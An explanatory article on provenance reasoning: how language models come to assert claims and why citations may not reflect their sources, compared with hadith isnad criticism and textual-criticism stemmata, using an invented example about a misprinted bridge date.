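# Provenance reasoning in language models: tracing where claims come from and how reliably they were passed on

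## What it means to know where a claim comes from

A claim's provenance is the history of who first made it and who passed it on before it reached the reader. Journalists and intelligence analysts work with provenance every day, as do historians and judges, who rarely saw the events they have to decide about. Provenance reasoning means inferring where a claim originated, what path it took, how reliable each step was and whether several reports of it are independent, then using the answers to judge how much to believe it.

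Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass on claims too. This makes them transmitters, the term for people, documents or programs that pass on claims. Whether they can also do provenance reasoning about their own answers or the documents they read is a newer question, and most experiments on it date from 2025 and 2026.

### How a language model comes to assert something

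A language model can assert a fact because it learned the fact in training, or because a person or a program put the fact in its context, the text available to the model when it answers. Facts learned in training are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set a model's weights in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses the most computing power. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when a prediction is wrong. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller dataset suited to a particular use. Some of that data comes from other models. In distillation, for instance, a "student"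 model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so a fact can enter the student's weights secondhand.

This procedure normally keeps no record of sources. Developers typically shuffle the training data and feed it to the model in random batches, according to *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). Each batch slightly changes a great many weights, adding to the changes from every other batch. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that no single weight holds a fact and that recall arises from patterns of activity across the network. Some traces of individual documents survive, since models sometimes repeat phrases from their training data word for word, but these traces don't identify their source. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024)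 call models "often oblivious" to the sources of what they know, and attribute this to standard pretraining, which neglects sources. A developer may have a complete list of the training documents, but the list can show only that the model was trained on a given page, not that the page is the reason for a given answer.

Text in a model's context, by contrast, can carry a title, an address or a sender's name. Much of it comes from retrieval (short for retrieval-augmented generation), in which a search program finds passages on the web or in a database and adds them to the context for the model to use in its answer. Users also paste in documents. An agent, which is an AI system that uses tools and works toward a goal with little human oversight, also receives results from its tools and messages from other agents.

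A passage in the context may have no effect on the answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) cites studies in which models often ignored text in the context when it conflicted with what they had learned in pretraining. The weights and the context can also each contain conflicting versions of a fact. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on sets of texts that contradicted one another. Some contradictions were explicit, while others emerged only after several steps of inference. All seven models still fell short at resolving them.

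### The bridge that opened in 1913

In an invented example, a bridge opens in 1913, and the town clerk enters the date in the town record. Years later a newspaper reporter looks up the record for an article about the bridge, but the typesetter swaps two digits and the paper prints 1931. The editor of an encyclopedia copies the date from the newspaper, and the owners of two websites copy it from the encyclopedia. Somebody then asks a language model when the bridge opened, and the model answers 1931 and cites one of the websites.

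A reader who follows the citation will find 1931 on the page. Further searching will turn up three more documents that give 1931, and only the town record contradicts them. Asking five separate questions shows what is wrong with choosing 1931 on the basis of this four-to-one count.

1. Who said it first? The newspaper did. The clerk wrote 1913, so the claim that the bridge opened in 1931 begins at the typesetter's desk and has no earlier history.

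2. By what path did it come? If the model took the date from the page it cites, the path runs from the newspaper to the encyclopedia, then to one website, then to the model. The other website lies off the path altogether. The citation covers only the last step.

3. How reliable was each step? The encyclopedia's editor and the website owners copied exactly what they saw. The typesetter alone failed. Accurate copying is a virtue in a transmitter, and here it preserved the mistake.

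4. How many independent reports are there? Two reports are independent when, given the truth of the matter, an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. Four documents give 1931 and all four depend on one misprint, so they count as one report. Even a correct newspaper article would have added little to the town record, since the reporter got the date there.

5. Is it true? It is not, but the other four answers do not prove that. They make 1913 far more likely, because the clerk wrote at the time and everything in favour of 1931 leads back to a single article. To settle the matter one would want something else, such as a dated photograph of the opening.

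The path is especially hard to establish when a model is the last to pass the claim on, because the model may have taken 1931 from its weights and cited the website afterwards. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) distinguishes these cases by experiment. For the bridge, this would mean replacing 1931 with, say, 1960 in every passage the model retrieves, including titles, and asking the question again. If the model then answers 1960, it is relying on the passages, but if it still answers 1931, the date came from its weights.

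On six open models, all small by current standards, they found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from the weights. The share depended on how far they shifted the dates. In the two models where they varied this, a shift of two to five years gave 4.6% and 8.5%, and a shift of more than a century gave 16.3% and 17.6%. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest of the six gave both the altered date and the one from its weights, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. The test had not allowed for this response. It is a rudimentary form of provenance reasoning, although it only detects a disagreement between the document and the weights.

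We have to ask separately whether a claim is true, because good sources are sometimes wrong and bad ones are sometimes right. The newspaper in the example could be the most careful in the county and still be wrong, and the clerk could have entered the planned date of a ceremony that a flood then delayed. Now suppose the owner of the second website is a poor typist and accidentally swaps the two digits back. The page then gives the right date, 1913, because the two mistakes cancel out. A reader who trusts it will believe something true but will have no good reason to trust the site's next date.

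In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced a popular estimate of how much of the globe lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer reviewed and gave no evidence for the number. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles, which had been cited 4,125 times in total, as well as in 13 other academic documents and 37 times in popular media. Some writers gave no source, and some changed the number or its context. The estimate therefore rests on one report, however many articles repeat it. Tracing it to that report does not show whether it is roughly correct, which would require measuring lichen cover.

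A false attribution can also appear alongside a true claim. For years, writers on medicine quoted William H. Stewart, a US Surgeon General of the 1960s, as having declared the fight against infectious disease won. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* shows that he never promoted that idea. The legend grew out of second-hand talk about statements he had made more than two decades earlier, and later citations exaggerated it. But plenty of verifiable sources confirm that prominent medical people did hold the belief from 1948 into the mid-1980s, so the accompanying claim about the medical profession was true.

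### Two other things called provenance

Much of the public discussion of provenance and AI concerns files. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains an open standard for recording where a photograph, video or document came from and how people or software have edited it. A camera or program that follows the standard compiles statements about the file, adds a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters them) and signs the result. Anyone with suitable software can then detect tampering. C2PA warns that provenance information alone cannot show that content is true or accurate. For example, a signed scan of the newspaper page would prove that the paper gave 1931 as the year the bridge opened, even though the bridge opened in 1913.

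European law uses marking for a narrower purpose. The EU's AI Act requires clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). A reader who saw such a label on an article about the bridge would learn that a machine wrote it, but not where the date came from.

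Other researchers use "model provenance" to mean the descent of one model from another. A company may suspect, for instance, that a competitor has fine-tuned its model and released it under a new name. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests for this with multiple-choice questions on which the original model consistently chooses a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely choose. If the suspect model gives the same wrong answers, it probably descends from the original. On 770 pairs of models, the method caught 87.8% of the related pairs at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones.

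None of this traces the answer 1931 to a newspaper, but lineage does matter when counting independent sources. If two chatbots both answer 1931 and one is descended from the other, their agreement is little more evidence than a single answer.

### Why developers and overseers of AI want it

One reason is that models produce far more answers than people can verify one by one. An early proposal, *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023), argued that models must point users to the parts of their training data that support what they write. It also acknowledged that readers might trust a model more because it cites sources, without checking them, especially when they are short of time. In the bridge example, even readers who checked the citation would be reassured. A model with some skill in provenance reasoning would notice that the encyclopedia and both websites depend on one article,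 and would look for the town record. Its overseers could then spend their time on the few places where claims originate. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), which proposes a tool for tracing claims to their evidence, anticipates that AI systems will handle information on people's behalf. If they do, the need for this skill will grow, because it may be that nobody opens the documents.

The other reason is deliberate deception. Marketers and propagandists plant a claim in a minor outlet, hoping larger ones will repeat it, and then cite the larger ones. Anyone who can put up a dozen web pages can try something similar on a model that searches the web. If the model judges a claim by the number of pages that repeat it, it will accept the claim. Checking whether the pages share an origin gives some protection, though a patient forger can vary the wording and dates to make them look unrelated.

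### Three older disciplines

People met these difficulties long before there were computers, and three disciplines in particular worked out methods for them.

Textual criticism deals with works that survive only in copies, such as the Greek and Latin classics. Scholars compare the copies and look for shared mistakes that two scribes are unlikely to have made independently, since these suggest a common ancestor. They use these mistakes to draw a family tree of the copies, called a stemma. Zhang and colleagues took the name of their test from this practice.

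Oral historians work with spoken testimony, from interviews with eyewitnesses to traditions that a community has handed down over generations. They often have no fixed text to compare. Each teller rebuilds the account from memory, so the historian has to judge what the retelling has dropped or changed, and whether the tellers have heard one another's accounts.

Hadith are reports about the Prophet Muhammad that Muslims preserved and passed on. A hadith comes with an isnad, a list of the people who transmitted it. In hadith criticism, scholars judged the honesty and memory of those people and asked whether each could have heard the report from the one before. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) adapts this system to networks of AI agents. It compares the requirement of an unbroken chain of transmitters to the chain of custody that courts require for physical evidence, and argues that no other tradition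 produced as complete a working method for grading sources.

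## Chains of named transmitters in hadith criticism

By the eighth century Muslims were citing reports about the Prophet as authority on law and belief, and some of those reports were false. To sort them, hadith critics separated the isnad (the chain of named transmitters) from the matn (the report itself) and examined the isnad one person at a time.

The opening hadith of *Sahih al-Bukhari*, the ninth-century collection that Sunni scholars generally rank highest, begins "Actions are by intentions". Al-Bukhari received it from al-Humaydi, al-Humaydi from Sufyan ibn Uyayna, and Sufyan from Yahya ibn Said. Yahya received it from Muhammad ibn Ibrahim al-Taymi, who received it from Alqama ibn Waqqas, who heard Umar ibn al-Khattab, the second caliph, quote the Prophet from the pulpit. Before accepting the report, a critic would examine each transmitter and each handover between them.

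Ibn Hajar al-Asqalani's fifteenth-century primer *Nukhbat al-Fikr* sets five conditions for calling a hadith sound. The transmitters must be upright and accurate, and the chain must have no gaps. The report must be free of hidden defects and must not contradict stronger evidence.

### Two grades for each transmitter

Critics grade a transmitter separately for integrity and precision. Integrity means honesty and decent religious conduct. Precision means passing on what one heard without changing it, whether from memory or from a carefully kept notebook. Critics need both grades because a transmitter can have either quality without the other. Sunni critics take for granted the integrity of the Companions, the believers who met the Prophet in person.

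Ibn Hajar lists ten grounds for faulting a transmitter. Lying is the gravest, followed by suspicion of lying. Others include gross mistakes, inattention and chronic forgetfulness. He also accounts for bias. He accepts a transmitter who holds unorthodox doctrines but does not preach them, unless the report supports those doctrines.

Critics judged the precision of a long-dead transmitter by comparing his reports with those his fellow students had from the same teacher. They gave a low grade to a student whose reports repeatedly disagreed with the rest. They collected these grades in biographical dictionaries, along with what they knew of each person's dates, home, teachers and students. The grades range from "most trustworthy of people" through "chronically forgetful" to "greatest of all liars".

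When critics disagree about a transmitter, Ibn Hajar sides with the one who finds fault, if that critic knows the criteria and gives specific reasons. Disagreement is common. In ISNAD-Bench, a collection of graded chains, agreement between critics is 0.331 on Cohen's kappa, according to its Hugging Face page, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Critics cannot grade some transmitters because too little is known about them. If only one person ever transmitted from a man, critics treat him as unidentifiable. Ibn Hajar also rejects an unnamed transmitter, even when the next person in the chain calls him trustworthy, because nobody else can check who he was. *Grading the Narrators* explains that the weakest transmitter sets the grade of the whole chain, however good the others are.

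### Gaps, open and concealed

Reliable transmitters are of little use if someone is missing between them. Critics named gaps according to where they fall in the chain and how many people are missing. In these definitions, a Successor is someone who met a Companion.

| Arabic term | What is missing |
|---|---|
| *mu'allaq* (suspended) | The compiler's own source, at the near end of the chain |
| *munqati'* (broken) | A transmitter somewhere in the middle |
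| *mu'dal* (problematic) | Two or more transmitters in a row |
| *mursal* | Whoever stood between a Successor and the Prophet |
| *mudallas* (concealed) | A transmitter whom the speaker has hidden behind vague wording |

Dates expose many of the open gaps. If a teacher died before his supposed student could talk, somebody is missing.

Concealment, or tadlis, is harder to catch. Suppose Salim studied for years with a famous teacher, Yusuf, but missed one lesson and got its contents from Bakr, a classmate with a bad memory. Salim would be lying if he said "Yusuf told me", but "from Yusuf" is literally true and leaves Bakr out of the chain. The dates don't reveal the omission, because Salim and Yusuf did know each other.

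Critics therefore paid close attention to wording. A transmitter who said "I heard" or "he told me" was claiming to have heard the report directly, whereas one who said "from" or "he said" was not. If the transmitter had no record of tadlis, critics usually took "from" to mean direct hearing as long as the two people were alive at the same time. Ibn Hajar preferred a stricter rule, that there must be proof they had met at least once. A transmitter with a record of tadlis had to say explicitly that he had heard the report.

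Even a chain with no gap and no weak member can contain a mistake. Critics called this a hidden defect and looked for it by gathering and comparing every version of a report. Suppose five students say their teacher passed on a Companion's own opinion, while a sixth, equally reliable student says the teacher attributed the words to the Prophet. The sixth student probably made a mistake, but nobody could discover it from his chain alone, because the right names are in the right order. Other hidden defects include a transmitter's comment mistakenly included in the matn and two names that have been swapped.

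### How a second chain changes the grade

A hadith that meets all five conditions is sound (*sahih*). If the transmitters are upright but somewhat less precise, it is good (*hasan*; some translators write "fair"). A hadith that fails a condition is weak, and one that comes from a known liar is forged.

Supporting chains can raise these grades. A good hadith with several chains becomes sound. A weak hadith can become good if another transmitter worth considering supports it and its weakness comes from a forgetful transmitter, one of unknown standing, a missing link or tadlis. Ibn Hajar calls such a hadith good "on the whole", not in itself. He does not include lying among these weaknesses. The distinction makes sense because two forgetful people are unlikely to make the same slip, while a liar can hear somebody else's report and invent a new chain for it.

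An extra chain strengthens a report only if it avoids the weak point in the first chain. If both chains pass through the same forgetful man, the second is no evidence that he remembered correctly. The critics used rules rather than numerical probabilities to decide how much a further report should raise one's confidence.

Mass transmission (*tawatur*) is at the top of the scale. So many people transmit the report at every stage that they could not plausibly have agreed on a lie or all made the same mistake. Ibn Hajar sets no fixed number of transmitters, but he holds that such a report gives certain knowledge, so nobody needs to examine them one by one. All other hadith are "solitary", even those with three or four separate chains, and their acceptance depends on examining their transmitters.

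"Sound" therefore has a narrower meaning than English readers may expect. Sadeki (2007), in *An Introduction to the Science of the Hadith*, reviews a translation of Ibn al-Salah's thirteenth-century handbook. Modern writers often fault the critics for grading some recognisably unhistorical hadith as sound. Sadeki replies that Ibn al-Salah used the word only to mean that the isnad and its variants meet certain formal criteria, which an unhistorical hadith can also meet.

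### A single line and then a crowd

The hadith on intentions is awkward for any method that counts witnesses, because only Alqama transmits it reliably from Umar, only Muhammad ibn Ibrahim from Alqama, and only Yahya ibn Said from Muhammad ibn Ibrahim. islam.wiki's *Commentary on the Forty Hadith of al-Nawawi* points out that the three transmitters after Umar were all Successors, so the report passed between members of one generation before it spread.

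Yahya died in 143 AH (760 or 761 CE), nearly 130 years after the Prophet's death. The hadith reached him through a single line of transmitters, but many of his students passed it on. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century scholar, wrote that more than 200 people transmitted it from Yahya. Ibn Hajar doubted this because he had searched the collections and could not find even 100. Other versions exist, some from Umar and some from other Companions, but critics found defects in all of them.

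Some people rejected the hadith because it had only one line of transmission. Ahmad ibn Hanbal, a leading early critic, had warned that most such reports come from liars. Most critics treated his warning as a reason for care rather than a rule, and they accepted the hadith because they found its transmitters reliable and nothing stronger contradicted it. Ibn Taymiyya, a later scholar, noted that *Sahih al-Bukhari* contains other hadith of the same kind.

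Another objection was that the report is anomalous. Al-Hakim, a tenth-century critic, used that term for any report given by only one trustworthy transmitter, and this report fits his definition. But the definition that prevailed was al-Shafi'i's, under which a report is anomalous only if it contradicts what others transmit, and Yahya's does not. A third group of objectors claimed that the chain was broken because Yahya had never heard hadith from Muhammad, nor Muhammad from Alqama. According to the commentary, however, many other reports show these men meeting and transmitting directly from one another.

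The hadith had many transmitters only after Yahya, so enthusiasts who called it mass-transmitted made the opposite mistake. At most, according to islam.wiki, its meaning could be called mass-transmitted, because the idea that intentions matter appears in many other texts.

A historian looking at the same chains would begin with Yahya. He is the common link, the transmitter at whom the chains of the many versions converge. So many of his students passed the hadith on that it is hard to doubt he taught it. If one student had made it up, the others would not have had it. This puts the hadith in circulation by about 760.

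The evidence for the hadith's earlier history comes only from Yahya. His students heard him say that Muhammad ibn Ibrahim had recited it and had named Alqama as his source. A hundred such students give strong evidence that Yahya taught the hadith, but they add no evidence about where he got it. The isnad looks like four witnesses in a row, but for this part of the chain it is Yahya's statement about the other three. An isnad is itself testimony, and people can invent one just as they can invent a saying.

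Hadith critics answered this by pointing to Yahya's record. He transmitted some 300 hadith, and his peers considered him trustworthy. If he was accurate wherever others could check him, they could reasonably believe him where they could not. The disagreement is largely over how far this inference extends. The biographies that establish his record come from later members of the same scholarly community, and a man who is careful about nearly everything may still misremember where he heard a favourite saying.

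It is also difficult to explain why, if Umar quoted the Prophet in a sermon to a whole congregation, only Alqama's account survives in a form that critics accept. Perhaps the others saw no need to repeat a familiar maxim, or perhaps there was no sermon. The chains do not establish which explanation is right. They give good reason to think that Yahya taught the hadith and named these sources, and a weaker reason, which depends on his character, to think that the sources were real.

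### Did the chains grow backwards?

Modern historians have argued for decades about how often people made up this early part of a chain. Joseph Schacht made the sceptical case in *The Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950), arguing that isnads grow backwards. In his account, a legal rule would begin as the opinion of an eighth-century jurist. Its supporters would later attribute it to a Successor, then to a Companion and finally to the Prophet, because citing an older authority won more arguments. On this view, an unusually perfect chain is a sign that it was made late.

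Schacht relied heavily on arguments from silence. If jurists were arguing over a question and nobody cited a hadith that would have decided it, he inferred that the hadith did not exist yet. He also drew attention to common links, and dated the start of a report's circulation to roughly the common link's lifetime.

Muhammad Mustafa Azami gave the best-known defence of the tradition in *Studies in Early Hadith Literature* (1968) and a later book on Schacht. He collected evidence that Companions and Successors wrote hadith down, and that the reports therefore did not depend on memory alone for a century. He also showed that the transmitters of a single hadith often lived in towns far apart, which would have made it hard for them to agree on a forgery. A jurist's silence about a particular hadith may mean only that he had never heard it or did not bother to quote it.

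That last point is strong and weakens many of Schacht's individual datings. The argument from early writing is less secure. Most of the early notebooks survive only in later copies or quotations, and their dates depend on the isnads attached to them, so this evidence is likely to persuade only people who already trust isnads.

G.H.A. Juynboll turned Schacht's remarks on the common link into a procedure. He drew all the chains of a hadith on one diagram and looked for partial common links, students of the common link who had several students of their own. The more partial common links there are, the more likely it is that the common link really taught the report. Yahya does well on this test, since his students included Malik ibn Anas and Sufyan ibn Uyayna, who both taught widely. Juynboll used the word "dive" for any lone chain that bypasses the common link to reach an older authority, and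 thought that somebody had probably invented it to make the report look better attested.

Michael Cook, in *Early Muslim Dogma* (1981), showed how a common link could be an illusion created by what he called the spread of isnads. Suppose that Bakr invents a saying and attributes it to his teacher Yusuf. Salim hears it from Bakr but would rather not cite a classmate, so he too says "from Yusuf". Another classmate does the same. A diagram of the chains shows Yusuf teaching the saying to three students, though he never said it.

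Salim's part in this is what the critics called tadlis. So traditional scholars and sceptics agree that tadlis happened, but they disagree about how common it was and whether the critics could catch most of it.

Cook also tested the common link against evidence outside the chains, using prophecies about the end of the world. A prophecy that is right about events up to a certain year and wrong from then on was probably composed around that year. In a 1992 article, Cook compared such dates with the dates from common links and found that they did not match. Andreas Görke later re-examined the material and thought the dates matched better than Cook had allowed. The test covered only a few traditions, and few hadith contain such clear evidence of their date.

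### Checking the chain against the wording

In 1996 Harald Motzki and Gregor Schoeler independently published a method, called isnad-cum-matn analysis, that checks a hadith's chains of transmitters (*isnads*) against its wording (*matn*). A historian gathers every surviving version of a hadith, draws the chains, marks the transmitter where they converge, known as the common link, and compares the texts line by line. If the chains are genuine, versions that came through one of the common link's students should share words and details that are missing from versions through another, because the wording changes differently along each line of transmission. If the groups of texts match the groups of chains, the historian can try to work out what the common link originally said.

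The match between wording and chain is useful evidence because it would be hard to fake. A forger who took the text from one branch and attached a chain from another would produce a version whose wording didn't fit its chain. A very careful forger could adjust the wording too, but he would need to know what was typical of each branch, and he would have had little reason to bother before anyone made such comparisons.

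The hadith on intentions is a small example of this. Its second half is about emigration, the move to Medina to join the Prophet. In the full version, whoever emigrated for God and His Messenger gets credit for that, and whoever emigrated for worldly gain or to marry a woman gets only what he went for. Parallel Quran's *sahih al bukhari 1*, the opening hadith of the collection, lacks the clause about God and His Messenger. Al-Bukhari got this version from al-Humaydi. But the clause is in al-Humaydi's own collection, as quoted by the online hadith library Tohed, and in Parallel Quran's *sahih al bukhari 4866*, which reached al-Bukhari through Malik. Most likely, Yahya taught the clause and it was lost after al-Humaydi, either because al-Bukhari cut it or because he heard a shortened version.

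Transmitters sometimes recorded such differences themselves. In Tohed's *Hadith 455*, two men report the saying from Hammad ibn Zayd, another of Yahya's students. The compiler notes that only one of them added the words "and each person has what he intended".

Comparisons like these reach back only as far as Yahya, because before him there is a single line of transmission and nothing to compare it to. The method stops at the common link for every hadith, and common links mostly belong to the third or fourth generation of Muslims, so its results begin at least sixty years after the events. It also needs many versions of a hadith, which most hadith don't have. Even a perfect reconstruction of what a common link taught wouldn't show whether the event took place.

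Motzki saw the typical common link as an early collector rather than an inventor. Such a collector taught large classes and named one source for each report, which would produce a single line of transmitters branching out to many students without any forgery. In a study published in 2000, he compared accounts of a raid in which Muslims killed Ibn Abi l-Huqayq, an opponent of the Prophet. He found common links whose versions differed in wording but shared a core, and argued that the core must be older than any of these common links.

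Joshua Little reached a more sceptical result with the same method in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Hadith of ʿĀʾišah's Marital Age* (2022). According to the hadith, Aisha was six or seven when she married the Prophet and nine when the marriage was consummated. Little compared the versions and argued that they all go back to Hisham ibn Urwa, a transmitter from Medina who moved to Iraq late in life. He explained chains that do not include Hisham as later borrowings, much as Cook would have.

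Little needed evidence from outside the chains to investigate the hadith's origins beyond the common link. The hadith is missing from early Medinan works where it would be expected, and Hisham's Iraqi students transmit it while his Medinan students do not. Little concluded that Hisham began circulating it in Iraq around the middle of the eighth century. The comparison of texts supports tracing the hadith back to Hisham. The claim that Hisham created it relies more on an argument from silence, and Azami's objection to Schacht applies there too, though the contrast between two groups of students is better evidence than the silence of a single jurist.

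### What classifiers and language models do with a hadith

Many people now ask chatbots about hadith. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that the answers commonly mentioned hadith without a book, chapter or number, and often opened with only "the Prophet said". Apparently invented references were rare. But without a reference, a reader cannot look up the isnad and begin to check it as hadith critics did.

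Other researchers have trained models to do the authentication. The highest scores come from *Pretrained Models Against Traditional Machine Learning for Detecting Fake Hadith* (2025). The researchers collected 7,008 genuine hadith and 1,536 fake ones and trained several programs to tell them apart. The best was AraBERT, a fairly small language model for Arabic. Its F1 score, which combines how many items a program finds with how often it is right about them, was 99.94% with the chains included and 98.23% without them. Simpler programs lost more, with decision trees falling from 99.59% to 87.89%. The researchers conclude that the isnad is crucial for authentication by machine, as it was for the scholars.

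The data do not support that conclusion. Every genuine hadith came from *Sahih al-Bukhari*, and every fake came from one website's list. A program could therefore score almost perfectly by learning to recognize al-Bukhari's collection, without learning anything about authenticity. The results with chains are especially doubtful. For the comparison, the researchers removed chains from the genuine hadith only, which suggests that the fakes had few or none. If so, the program only had to detect whether a text opened with a list of names. The most important case, a forged hadith with an impressive isnad, would probably be classified as genuine.

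The same paper mentions a 2016 program that sorted hadith into four grades and took account of the order of the narrators. When a chain contained narrators who were absent from its training data, the program classified the hadith as forged. A human critic would have called those narrators unknown and looked for them in a biographical dictionary.

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 general and Arabic language models on multiple-choice questions. About 1,000 of these asked for the grade of a hadith: authentic, good, weak or fabricated. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 82.9% right, well above the 25% expected from guessing but below the 95% or more it scored on the other three kinds of hadith question. GPT-5 got 76.1%.

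None of the models could have used the chain, because the researchers had removed it so that models could not recognise a collection by its narrators' names. The hadith came from the six canonical Sunni collections, whose grades are in print, so a model may have remembered the answers. The "fabricated" items were pieces of Arabic poetry, not hadith. If these made up a quarter of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash spotted every one, it was right on about 77% of the real hadith. A good score on this test shows that a model was trained on a wide range of texts, but not that it can work out a grade.

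In contrast, *IsnadGuard* ignores the matn. Its developers built a network of who transmitted from whom, using Sanadset 650K, a dataset of about 650,000 narrations. They then damaged some of the chains by swapping a narrator or splicing two chains together. Ibn Hajar mentions that scholars sometimes swapped names on purpose to test one another. Given one damaged and one intact chain, the program ranks the damaged one as more suspicious 83.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a simple count of how often each pair of narrators occurs together.

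This program does use the chain and can often identify the bad link, but it learned to catch random damage. A competent forger would pick a famous teacher and one of his well-known students. That link occurs hundreds of times elsewhere, so it would look normal to a program that relies on such patterns. Salim's "from Yusuf" would also pass.

Before a program can look up a narrator's reputation, it has to identify which narrator a name refers to. Many narrators share a name, and sometimes their fathers' names match too. Ibn Hajar devotes a chapter to telling them apart. Wirahman (2026), in *Linking Hadith Narrator Identities Across Heterogeneous Arabic Biographical Databases*, describes tens of thousands of narrators whose records are spread across databases. Haque and Islam (2026), in their critical review *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models*, conclude that large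 language models have not solved this problem. They cite a dataset of 280,000 artificial chains built to train programs to identify narrators. Programs did well on artificial chains but noticeably worse on real ones.

Haque and Islam also find that most work in the field still depends on the six canonical collections or parts of them. Their texts are clean and regular, so programs that succeed on them may fail elsewhere. Sanadset, which draws on 926 books, contains many narrations that do not fit the patterns earlier programs relied on. In longer works, human readers disagree even about where the isnad ends and the matn begins.

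A more basic problem is that nearly all authentication studies use hadith from books, whose grades scholars settled long ago, as *Fabricating Holiness* (2025) observes. People need help with the sayings they meet on social media or in speeches, often without an isnad. If a saying is in the books, a search will usually find its chains and grade, so a program that predicts the grade from the wording adds little. Somebody has to trace the origin of any other saying. A fair test of tracing would include forgeries with plausible chains and would supply the other versions of each report, since critics found hidden defects by comparing versions. AraBERT and IsnadGuard evaluated each hadith separately, and IslamicMMLU gave models only a matn and four answer choices.

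## Family trees of copies in textual criticism

Editors of Greek, Latin and medieval works rarely have a list of the people who passed a text on, as hadith critics do. Scribes seldom noted which book they had copied from, and most of those books have disappeared. Editors therefore have to use the mistakes in the remaining copies to work out how they are related.

Textual critics call each surviving copy a witness. The family tree, or stemma, also includes lost copies that critics infer from the surviving ones. The archetype is the most recent lost copy from which all the witnesses descend. It may be centuries younger than the author's original, and for many Latin and Greek classics it dates only from the age of Charlemagne. An indicative error is a mistake that two copyists are unlikely to make independently and that a later copyist would find hard to correct.

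### The rule of shared errors

Scholars name the procedure after Karl Lachmann, the German classicist who reconstructed a lost manuscript in his edition of Lucretius, but he had less to do with it than the name suggests. According to the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020), many scholars developed it over more than a century, and Gaston Paris first stated its principles clearly in his 1872 edition of an Old French life of Saint Alexis. Paul Maas, another German classicist, turned it into a strict set of rules in *Textkritik* (1927) and a 1937 article.

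The editor first compares the witnesses word by word and lists every difference. Some differences are plainly mistakes, and the editor groups the witnesses by the mistakes they share, then sets aside any witness copied from another surviving one. Once the tree is complete, the editor uses it to choose between readings, which are the words each witness has at a given point in the text. These choices yield the text of the archetype. If the archetype itself contained mistakes, the editor has to correct them by conjecture.

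Shared errors, unlike shared correct readings, are evidence that two copies have a common ancestor. Suppose that one copyist in 500 would swap the last two digits of 1913. Two copyists working separately would both do so once in 250,000 cases. But if both copied from the same scribe's book, a single slip by that scribe would put the error in both copies, and the chance of that is 1 in 500. The shared error is therefore 500 times more likely if the copies have a common ancestor. If both copies have the correct date, their agreement is expected either way, because two separate copyists would both get it right 99.6% of the time and a single scribe would get it right 99.8% of the time.

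The method can therefore show that two witnesses are related but not that they are independent, because a perfect copy contains no evidence of its source.

Seneca's *Apocolocyntosis*, a satire on the dead emperor Claudius, survives in three main manuscripts. Two of them have the meaningless *actibus* where Seneca wrote *ac talibus* ("and such"), so they descend from a lost copy that the third does not. All three have *famam* or *fama* ("fame") where he must have written *Fabam*, part of the name of a cheap stage show. That mistake was therefore already in the archetype.

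Maas also gave rules for comparing two witnesses. If one has every error of the other and at least one more, it is probably a copy of the other. If they share errors but each also has errors of its own, both descend from a lost copy. Physical evidence can settle which manuscript was copied from which. In a manuscript of Euripides that editors call L, a speck of straw was stuck to the page until 1960, and the scribe of another manuscript, P, copied it as punctuation. An editor can discard a copy like P, except for passages that its source has since lost, because everything else it adds to the source is a later change.

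### Four copies of one notice

Suppose the town clerk also wrote a short notice about the bridge's opening. The notice is lost, but four later copies survive. All four name the mayor who cut the ribbon, and his gravestone shows that he died in 1920.

| Copy | Year | Toll | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1913 | twopence | the band |
| B | 1931 | twopence | the builder's name |
| C | 1931 | tenpence | the flood |
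| D | 1931 | tenpence | the flood and the mayor's first name |

The man said to have opened the bridge in 1931 died in 1920, so the date is an error. B, C and D all share it, and the editor supposes that they descend from a lost copy, X, whose writer swapped the digits. Neither B nor C is the source of the other, because B lacks the builder's name and C lacks the flood. D repeats all of C's mistakes and adds one, so the editor treats it as a copy of C and discards it. A is not the source of the others, because they all mention the band and A does not.

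```
      Notice (lost)
       /        \
      A        X (lost)
               /     \
              B       C
                      |
                      D
```

Three copies give 1931 and one gives 1913. On the tree, however, B, C and D count as a single witness, X, so each date has one witness. The mayor's death then settles the question in favor of 1913. For the toll, either sum is plausible and the copies are split two against two, but the tree favors twopence. A and B are on different branches and both give twopence, most likely because both preserve what the clerk wrote. Tenpence is a mistake that C introduced and D repeated.

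If a fifth copy had come down from the notice by a third route and had also given 1913, the editor could have settled the year without the gravestone, because two of the three branches would have agreed.

Critics have objected since the 1920s that this reasoning is circular, because the editor has to recognise errors to draw the tree and then uses the tree to identify errors. This does little harm if the editor builds the tree from errors that are obvious without it, such as a dead man cutting a ribbon, and then uses it to decide doubtful cases, such as the toll. In practice, editors revise the tree several times as they get to know the text, a process Roelli compares to a spiral rather than a circle.

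### Coincidence and contamination

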